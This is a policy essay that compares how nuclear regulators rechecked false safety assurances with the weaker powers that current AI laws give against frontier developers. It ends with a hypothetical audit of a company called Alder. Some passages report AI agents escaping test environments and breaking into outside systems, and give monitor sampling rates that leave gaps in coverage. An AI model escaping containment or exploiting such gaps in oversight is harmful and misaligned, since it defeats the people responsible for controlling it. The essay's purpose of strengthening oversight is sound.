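The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* of 24 October 1996 required the company to write a plan for handling safety complaints and protecting the people who made them. It also required the company to hire a second outside organisation to monitor how it carried out the plan, and barred that organisation from using anyone who had been directly involved in the activities it would oversee. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose staff had free access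 to the site, surveyed employees, audited the company's investigations of harassment, and reported to the Commission and the company at least every three months.

The consultants first had to encourage anyone who brought them a safety concern to tell the company, and then to tell the NRC. If the person refused to do either, the consultants would accept the complaint and pass it to the NRC themselves. People who distrusted both organisations could therefore speak to someone else, although the NRC could still learn who they were.

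The order set no end date. Oversight would last until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the problem. That standard is vague, but a count of completed tasks would be a hard way to define a workplace where people feel safe to speak. The Commission voted to end the order in March 1999, nine months after it allowed the third reactor to restart. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that four commissioners agreed and the chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, disapproved in part.

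### The restart vote at Millstone

Sargent & Lundy examined 15 of the third reactor's 88 most important systems in detail. The NRC had defined four levels of finding in advance. Level 1 meant that a system could not do its job, and Level 2 meant that one of its duplicate parts could not. Level 3 meant that the system would work but did not meet its licence or design requirements. Level 4 covered minor errors. By 21 May 1998 the firm had found nothing at Levels 1 or 2, 18 problems at Level 3 and 580 at Level 4.

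The staff decided not to examine more systems. Callan accepted that the other systems might contain similar errors, but expected those to be minor too. Many of the Level 4 findings were calculation errors, which he thought the company could reduce over time. His conclusion was reasonable, particularly because the NRC had not relied on the contractor alone. Its own inspectors had raised the possibility that trapped air would stop some safety pumps from working. The company satisfied them that it would not, but only after reviewing about 25 systems.

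In May the Commission agreed, with conditions, that the company had made enough progress on employee complaints, quality assurance and its repair backlog, but it withheld permission to restart until after a public briefing on 2 June. All four commissioners approved the restart on 15 June (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Commission Voting Record*, 1998). They left Callan to confirm that the company had finished the remaining work, and he gave final approval two weeks later (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Staff Authorizes Northeast Utilities to Begin Restart of Millstone Unit 3*, 1998).

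Opponents had many chances to speak but little power. *Millstone Commission Meeting Rescheduled* (1998), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put public interest groups on the programme for 2 June. According to a note with the NRC's restart memorandum, the speakers received Callan's long paper only a few days before the meeting, and the general public received it at the meeting. One group, the Citizens Regulatory Commission, had asked to take part in formal proceedings on two proposed licence changes. The company had determined that the systems involved would work without those changes, so the restart did not have to wait for the proceedings. The NRC could have published the paper two weeks before the briefing with little trouble, since the reactor had already been shut for more than two years.

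### The objections to restarting Diablo Canyon

The reinstatement of Diablo Canyon's licence was more bitterly contested. The Commission fully restored permission for low-power testing in April 1984 and met on 2 August to consider full-power operation. Palladino asked his colleagues to decide first whether they had enough information, and only then whether to approve. This sequence was sensible because the staff were still working through some 1,400 allegations about the plant.

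A chart at the meeting listed 724 of these allegations as unresolved. The staff had reached conclusions on about 300 of them but had not yet published the results, which left roughly 400. The staff had screened every allegation and believed that none of those 400 had to be settled before full power. Many allegations were duplicates, and about 1,000 came from about a dozen people. Jack Martin, who led the NRC's regional staff, said that if he had checked 125 of one person's 200 complaints and none had proved correct, he worried less about the rest.

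Denton said the allegations had led to fewer than ten physical changes at the plant, but that number is a better measure of the hardware than of how PG&E worked. He agreed with complaints that engineers on site had exceeded their authority when they changed the design of small pipes. PG&E had to reanalyse every support those engineers had designed, although few needed changing. The Labor Department had also upheld several complaints of harassment.

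Martin had better evidence from Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which he had hired to compare parts of the plant with the drawings. Its staff checked more than 500 pipe supports, about 120 connections between steel beams and several hundred supports for electrical cables, and found few deficiencies. They were working for the NRC, not PG&E, and their checks did not depend on the allegations.

The most prominent dissenter was Isa Yin, an NRC engineer who had inspected the plant's pipe supports. In April, on the day the Commission was due to vote on low-power operation, he had told it that PG&E's design procedures for the supports had broken down. The Commission set up a team, including Yin, to examine his concerns. He left the team about two weeks before its findings went to a technical panel in July.

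Yin told the Washington Post that he "wasn't allowed to follow up the questions" he had. He said the team had spent only three days on PG&E's design records when it needed a few weeks. Richard Vollmer, who led the team, replied that three days had been enough and that Yin had missed some of the work because of his own schedule. All the other members thought the plant was safe.

The newspaper article is attached to a petition by the Government Accountability Project (1984), whose lawyer represented both the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and whistleblowers at the plant. The petition asked the Commission to bring Yin back and give him the freedom to finish his inquiry. It also demanded hearings on more than 1,000 disputed facts. One whistleblower, Charles Stokes, complained that he had spent weeks asking the NRC for documents he needed to check PG&E's answers. He also objected that the staff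 had audited only 21 of the 357 pipe supports covered by the latest review.

By August the NRC had also asked for the opinion of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. Denton told the commissioners that the staff had taken Yin's concerns seriously but the disagreement remained. Yin attended to explain his views. The Commission authorised full power that month.

A single dissenting inspector should not be able to keep a plant closed indefinitely, and the Commission was entitled to believe the majority of the team. But it should have given Yin the few weeks he wanted. The recheck had already lasted more than two and a half years, so a few more weeks would have added little delay, and they would have answered the complaint that he had never had a proper chance to test his objection. Hearings on all 1,000 disputed facts could have taken years, and many of those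 facts had no obvious bearing on the plant's safety.

### The authority's own conflict of interest

The NRC was also judging its own earlier work. It had licensed Diablo Canyon six days before PG&E reported the mirror-image error, so any serious new defect would have been more evidence that its review had been poor. By 1984 it had also approved Teledyne and the plan for the recheck, so rejecting the results would have meant admitting another mistake.

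The whistleblowers' lawyer accused the NRC's staff of making misleading statements to the commissioners before the April vote. The agency's internal auditors were investigating 16 such allegations. According to the petition, the auditors had interviewed the accused officials but none of the whistleblowers, and were not allowed to make findings of fact. The petition gives only one side's account, but if it is accurate, the investigation could hardly have settled whether the allegations were true.

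The NRC was more open about its own failings at Millstone. In an August 1996 letter to the company, it acknowledged signs of weakness in its oversight of the plant, and a review group examined how the company and the NRC had handled ten years of employee complaints. A new Special Projects Office supervised the recheck. Letting the state council choose some of the systems to recheck was probably the most useful safeguard, because the council had not approved any of the original work and could pick a system the NRC might have preferred to avoid.

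The authority must make the final decision because it is legally responsible for the licence. But the officials who accepted the original assurance should not judge the recheck. They should explain what they relied on, and other officials should decide whether the new evidence is better. Dissenting inspectors should be able to publish their objections before the vote, together with the staff's reply.

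### Who pays

PG&E paid for Diablo Canyon's recheck at first, but an electricity company can ask its regulator to let it recover reasonable costs from customers. In 1987 California's attorney general asked the state's utilities regulator to hold PG&E responsible for the cost of the verification programme and the delay. PG&E protested that it could lose $2.5 billion before presenting any evidence.

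The California Public Utilities Commission (1988) partly agreed with each side. It accepted that the NRC had suspended the licence, required the recheck and later restored the licence, and it would not let PG&E argue that these actions were wrong. But it refused to treat the NRC's criticisms of PG&E's quality assurance as proven, because the agency had adopted them in 1981 without a hearing. PG&E could therefore still argue that it had behaved reasonably. Suspending a licence without a hearing protects the public sooner, but the findings behind it may count for less when someone later decides who should bear the cost.

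The parties settled the wider case later in 1988 with an agreement that tied PG&E's income from the plant to how much electricity the plant produced.

If customers pay for a recheck, the managers whose controls failed lose little. If shareholders pay, the company has a stronger reason to get its safety assurances right, but also to resist widening the recheck when reviewers find errors. The authority can reduce that resistance by setting rules in advance for widening the recheck.

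An authority could choose the reviewing firm, sign the contract and send the developer the bill. The reviewers would then have less reason to please the developer, and taxpayers would not have to pay. But the reviewers might want to please the authority, which might prefer not to hear that it should never have granted the licence. They should therefore publish their findings, as Sargent & Lundy did.

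## What the law allows when an AI developer's assurance is false

The NRC could suspend PG&E's licence, and FDA could stop reviewing Ranbaxy's applications, because both companies needed permission to do what they wanted. As of December 2026, no authority in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get a licence or other approval before training or releasing a frontier AI model, so there is no licence to suspend if the company's safety assurances prove untrue. China comes closer to licensing. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, though the assessment is largely about the content of the chatbot's answers.

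OpenAI once argued for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. Lawmakers have since moved towards requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company will assess and limit its models' worst risks.

American federal oversight is still largely voluntary. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the White House and developers were discussing voluntary safety standards for new models, following an executive order in June. The government has also used export controls, which were designed for another purpose. It imposed them on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them at about the start of July. Export controls can keep a model from foreign users, but they include no procedure for checking its developer's safety claims.

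A developer that knowingly lies to a federal agency may commit a crime, even during voluntary talks. A prosecution could punish the people responsible, but it would not get the model retested. An authority that wants a retest needs the power to demand evidence and order tests, and sometimes to suspend the model's use in the meantime.

### What California's SB 53 forbids

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). Any company that trains one is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

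A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

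Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a blog post because it is not limited to official documents. The NRC's rule on complete and accurate information is narrower because it does not cover such public statements.

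The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive announces that a model will not help anyone make nerve gas without first asking the company's testers, who know that it does help when asked in certain languages. The executive may be sincere, but failing to ask was probably unreasonable, so the exemption would probably not apply. If the testers had searched carefully and missed the problem, the exemption would probably apply. The NRC's rule has no such exemption.

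SB 53 requires no statements under oath, and it does not require a named executive to sign the framework or the risk summaries. It therefore does not create the personal responsibility that the nuclear oath does.

The act also does little to help the state check whether a developer's statement is true. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They may remove sensitive information from the documents they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the act gives no official an express right to inspect them. The attorney general can use the state's general investigative powers, including subpoenas, but no official can order a developer to repeat its tests or withdraw a model.

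Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The act does not define a single violation, so a false claim repeated in ten documents could be one violation or ten. The act also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section applies only to large ones, which looks like a drafting gap.

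The definition of a frontier model could also leave out dangerous models. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build a very capable model with fewer operations than the definition's threshold of 10²⁶. California's Department of Technology must report each year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating, but it can only recommend changes.

### The employees who know

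Because California has so little power to inspect, it depends heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain workers who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company. The worker must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

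If an employee sues and shows that reporting a problem contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation.

These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a false claim while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. Outside contractors have less protection, which matters because they often do the work that an assurance describes. At Hamaoka, for instance, a contractor ran the earthquake simulations.

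### What legislators removed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stronger. In response to opponents, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed.

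They also dropped independent audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive versions, shows that from 2030 large developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to report whether they had substantially followed their own safety protocols. The auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general. Of all the cuts, this one probably did the most to make false assurances harder to discover. A higher penalty helps only when the state knows a statement is false, and an audit is one of the few ways to find out.

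*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that even the weakened ban goes too far, because companies will avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all if any statement might later be called misleading. The NRC had a similar worry about its own label for false statements. The good-faith exemption answers much of this objection, and large developers must publish their risk assessments anyway. But they might still say less in interviews and voluntary research, where the law lets them stay silent.

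### Perjury in the SB 1047 drafts

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have come closer to the sworn application for a reactor. The April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to decide, before training a very large model, whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability. Examples included helping to create a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, or enabling cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

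A developer that could rule this out would send a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certificate explaining why, under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it would have to meet stricter requirements, including being able to shut the model down completely. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have to sign a yearly certification that it was complying.

The SB 1047 draft forgave a good-faith error in a safety certificate if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the stricter requirements. This rule was clever because it also required the developer to address the danger, whereas SB 53's exemption depends only on how the developer came to make a false statement. The state would not have needed an emergency order, because a developer that kept operating the model would have lost its protection.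 But the 30-day limit was too short, since people often discover what a model can do months after its release.

The perjury provision was less well designed. A claim made before training about what a model will be able to do is a forecast, and perjury covers only statements that the signer believes to be untrue, so an optimistic executive could have signed honestly and been wrong. It would have made more sense to require an oath about facts, such as which tests the company had done and whether it had reported all the results.

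Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act started out stronger than SB 53 but became more like it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, who removed this prohibition. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

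Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about them. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million.

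The act also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers must register with that office. Registration is not a licence, because the office cannot refuse to register a developer for having an unsafe model. New York has not given the office the power to suspend or recall a model either. But financial regulators have long experience of examining companies' records, so the office may become better at noticing false statements than an attorney general who mainly responds to complaints.

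Illinois has a frontier safety law too, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers now in force. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

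Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. The answers are not sworn, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A developer remains responsible for false information that its lawyers supply on its behalf.

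If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The Commission can therefore, in effect, order a retest without first proving that anyone lied.

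Article 93 then lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are requests under the act, but a developer that ignores one can be fined on the same scale. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead, which resembles the voluntary standstill PG&E offered at Diablo Canyon.

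The Commission cannot restrict a model solely because a developer gave a false answer. It must also show that the restriction is necessary and appropriate. The act largely excludes models that a company has not put on the market, so it might not cover untrue claims about a model that a developer used only for its own research. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how willing it is to use them.

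### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

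OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

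Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work.

The appeal board at Diablo Canyon settled a similar dispute by rejecting PG&E's narrow reading of its own application and ordering the missing pipe analysis. California has no equivalent board for AI. The attorney general could ask a court to fine OpenAI for breaking its framework, and the court would have to interpret the framework's wording, but SB 53 does not provide for an order requiring OpenAI to test the model's autonomy again.

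The complaint raises two legal issues. Failing to follow the framework is a violation even if everything OpenAI said about it was true. Falsely claiming to have followed it would be another violation, unless OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed the claim. The framework's ambiguous wording helps OpenAI more on the second issue. OpenAI's position is weakest on timing, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could have corrected the wording that way instead of explaining it in a report about one model.

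The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation since.

### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Attorneys general have made more use of older laws. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in state court. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accused the company of aggressively marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The first paragraph of the office's *Complaint* (2026) says "Not so" in response to OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

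Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida wants damages, the return of profits and up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also wants court orders changing how the company operates. One would stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

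Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states still have to prove their claims, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with them.

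Most of these alleged harms would not count as catastrophic risks under SB 53, because they happen to one person at a time. Consumer protection law has no such threshold and no minimum amount of computing power. It also lets attorneys general demand documents, and a court can order a company to change or withdraw a product. A settlement could go further, since a state could ask OpenAI to accept audits and deadlines like those in Ranbaxy's consent decree. But a lawsuit can take years, and the product usually stays on sale in the meantime.

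In a separate demand, fifteen states called for transparency from OpenAI after an incident in July 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Lau and colleagues describe how an OpenAI agent, running on two of the company's models, escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI accepted responsibility and said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. The coalition contends that OpenAI had released an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight, but Lau and colleagues call the agent unreleased, so even the basic description of the incident is in dispute.

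SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report this incident to California, and an authority can hardly recheck an assurance about containment if it isn't told when containment fails. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, because legislators narrowed the definition to cover actual harm. OpenAI would also have had to report the escape if the model had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception.

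### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what would trigger government action.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, relies mainly on outside checkers. Developers above certain levels of revenue and AI spending would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their safety frameworks. The largest would also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether those frameworks were good enough.

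The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, as the outside reviewers did at Millstone. A senior member of the verification firm would have to certify that each report was accurate and omitted nothing material, but the developer would not have to make any sworn statement.

The ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only inaccuracies or false impressions that developers knowingly convey in the reports they publish with new models. VEPCO, which believed its statements about North Anna, would not have violated such a rule. A separate provision penalises the largest developers for material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports they must send the government after each assessment. That provision has no explicit knowledge requirement. Penalties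 for either violation could reach $1 million a day.

The bill is much better on rechecking. The Commerce official in charge could order a new assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or after a safety incident. A verifier that found one of the developer's earlier representations to be materially misleading or no longer accurate would have seven days to report it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, points out that losing control of a model would have to be reported within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.

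To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training and internal use as well as public release. The Secretary could act on a preliminary determination, and without warning if the danger left no time to give one. This first order would last at most 45 days. It could end sooner if the developer asked for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

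A false assurance would not be enough on its own for such an order, because the Secretary would need to find an actual risk. The NRC, by contrast, could suspend Diablo Canyon's licence because of uncertainty. The bill's definition requires only a present or impending risk, not an impending disaster, but a developer could still argue that uncertainty about its tests is not evidence of danger. At Diablo Canyon, about two years passed before PG&E satisfied the NRC and could load fuel. To keep a model offline that long, the Secretary would have to renew the final order about seven times.

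Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three proposals to a licence. If the regulator discovered a false statement in time, it could withhold approval until the developer corrected the evidence.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Like the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear reactors, they would be well placed to notice if what a company published differed from what its tests showed. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

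All three proposals may change. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from enforcing many of their own rules on frontier developers, so a narrower federal ban on false statements could have replaced California's. In November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of that month. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

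### The four remedies under each law

The table shows whether an authority could use each of the four responses against a frontier developer whose safety assurance proved false.

| Law or proposal | Stop the model | Redo the safety analysis | Inspect records and the model | Audit earlier statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | No | No | Records only, through the attorney general's general powers | No set procedure |
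| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Limited, mainly through required reports | No set procedure |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, if necessary and appropriate | Yes, by the Commission or its experts | Yes, including source code | Possible through demands for information |
| State consumer protection laws (in force) | Only through a court or settlement | Only through a court or settlement | Records, by legal demand | Possible in an investigation or settlement |
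| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposed) | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, at any time for the largest developers | Yes, mainly through outside verifiers | Partly, through verifiers' duty to report misleading claims |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, including by withholding approval | Through government evaluations | Through government evaluations | Would depend on the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft (proposed) | Yes | Through government evaluations | Yes, by evaluators inside companies | Would depend on the regulator |

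No law in force in the United States lets a safety regulator order a frontier model offline because its developer's assurances were false. The European Commission could probably use all four remedies, but only for models on the European market.

### Whether licensing would help

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot help anyone design a dangerous virus, and an outside scientist shows that it can. In California the attorney general could investigate and eventually sue, while the model stayed available. If the model needed a licence, the authority could suspend the licence and tell the developer to show that it had fixed the problem and checked its other claims. The developer would have a strong reason to produce evidence quickly, as Volkswagen did once regulators refused to approve its new cars.

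A licence application would also show the authority what to recheck, as PG&E's did at Diablo Canyon. AI developers' promises are scattered across frameworks, model reports and interviews, and the developers can revise the frameworks themselves. An application would put the important promises in one place, and the law could require someone to swear to the facts.

A licence does not prevent false assurances or ensure that anyone notices them. At Hamaoka, the NRA broadly accepted the manipulated figures. An AI regulator could have even more difficulty, because it would have to compete with developers for experts and review models that change much faster than reactors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes a related criticism of a plan for compulsory government testing before release, under which developers could go ahead if the testers missed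 a deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the agency's capacity. A licensing authority without enough staff would have to choose between delaying safe models and approving ones it had barely examined.

Licensing also gives the authority a reason to defend its earlier decision, as happened with the NRC at Diablo Canyon. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Although verifiers don't approve models on the government's behalf, they too have earlier reports to defend, and they depend on developers for income. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes, giving them less reason to be careful.

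If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, people can keep using copies after the authority suspends the licence. Licensing before release would be most valuable for such models, because the authority could not stop their use afterwards. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the authority could still act after release.

To address false assurances alone, Congress could get much of the benefit of licensing from a narrower law. If a developer made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, an authority could order a recheck by a fixed date without proving intent or an imminent disaster. If the developer missed the date or could not support its claim, the authority could restrict the model until the developer supported the claim. This would put the burden of proof on the developer that made the false statement, as suspension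 did at Diablo Canyon, while other developers could still release models without prior approval. The authority would need a way to find false statements, so the law would also have to require the audits that California removed from SB 53.

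## What rechecking an AI developer's claims would involve

An authority that could order such a recheck would still need to know what to ask for. No authority has yet used this power on an AI developer, so this section uses an invented example.

Suppose a company called Alder sells a general-purpose AI model. In March its chief technology officer swears that Alder monitors all use of the model by its own staff and that the model passed 12 dangerous-capability tests. These tests measure whether the model can help with things such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In May an employee shows the authority that one research team has been running the model for ten weeks on separate machines whose logs never reached the monitoring system. The team was using it as an agent, meaning it carried out long tasks on a computer by itself.

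The employee has disproved only the claim about monitoring. But the same officer swore to the test results, so the authority now has less reason to believe them.

### Stopping the unmonitored work

The authority should first order Alder to preserve its records, because many companies' systems automatically delete logs after a few weeks. It can then stop the unmonitored agents immediately. Alder would have little basis to object, because it swore that there were none. The authority has less reason to withdraw the model from the public yet, because the employee's evidence does not concern the public service.

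AI companies voluntarily made similarly narrow stops in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agent had broken into outside systems, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that on 23 July the company found signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed off. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about the incidents, noted that OpenAI had quarantined the research model involved in its incident and held back its largest planned training run.

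### Redoing the analysis of monitoring

Alder's claim to monitor "all" internal use could mean that a monitor checks every request, or that it checks a sample of every kind of request. The security blog ai.rud.is gives Anthropic's sampling rates in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment of catastrophic risks. One monitor checked every extended-reasoning response from common agent software. Another, which also read the prompts, checked 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other requests involving tools, and about 0.02% of everything else.

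If the monitor checked 0.2% of requests, it would miss a single harmful request 499 times in 500. If an agent made 500 harmful requests, the monitor would have about a 63% chance of checking at least one. Unlike Anthropic, which disclosed gaps in its coverage, Alder swore that it had none, so the authority should make Alder state in writing what it meant.

Next, the reviewers need a source other than the monitoring system that lists all internal use. They can use Alder's server records, which show how much text the model produces. Suppose that in one week the servers produced 60 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the monitor received 54 billion. The employee's team accounts for 4 billion of the missing tokens. The reviewers trace the other 2 billion to a contractor's account and to an old exemption that engineers set up for debugging.

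All three gaps arose because any team could connect to the model without telling the people who ran the monitoring. If Alder had dealt only with the machines the employee reported, a third of the unmonitored use would have continued.

### Repeating the tests on archived weights

For each of the 12 tests, the reviewers trace the result back to a training run and forward to the decision to release the model. A training run produces many saved versions of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The reviewers calculate a hash for the checkpoint Alder tested and another for the one it released. If the hashes differ, the result came from a different checkpoint than the one released. This would resemble the mirror-image error at Diablo Canyon, because each result could be correct but apply to the wrong version.

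Suppose the hashes differ for four of the tests. Alder ran those tests two weeks before release, then trained the model further to follow instructions better. The reviewers load both versions from the archive and repeat the tests. Three results barely change. The fourth test measures how often the model completes a difficult step in a cyberattack, and Alder had set a limit of 5%. The earlier version had succeeded in four of 100 attempts, but the released version succeeds in nine.

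This isn't yet good evidence of a difference, because a model's output is partly random. Two versions with the same ability would differ by five or more successes about one time in five. So the reviewers make 1,000 attempts with each version. The earlier one succeeds 41 times and the released one 88 times, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The extra training probably made the model better at cyberattacks, and the released version exceeds Alder's own limit. The authority now has a reason to suspend the public service, even if everyone at Alder believed the model had passed.

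The reviewers also need to know exactly how Alder ran each test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned that results can change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are arranged. Anthropic advised developers to document their settings so that others could reproduce the results.

The reviewers should first repeat each test with the original settings to check whether Alder reported its result correctly. They should then find out what the model can do with better tools and more time. A model that passes under the original settings but fails with better tools may be dangerous, even though Alder's statement about the test was true.

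### Enlarging the search

The reviewers and the authority should agree on the consequences of an error before the reruns begin. At Alder, a failure in any of the four tests might require the reviewers to repeat the other eight and check every other model the company trained further after testing it.

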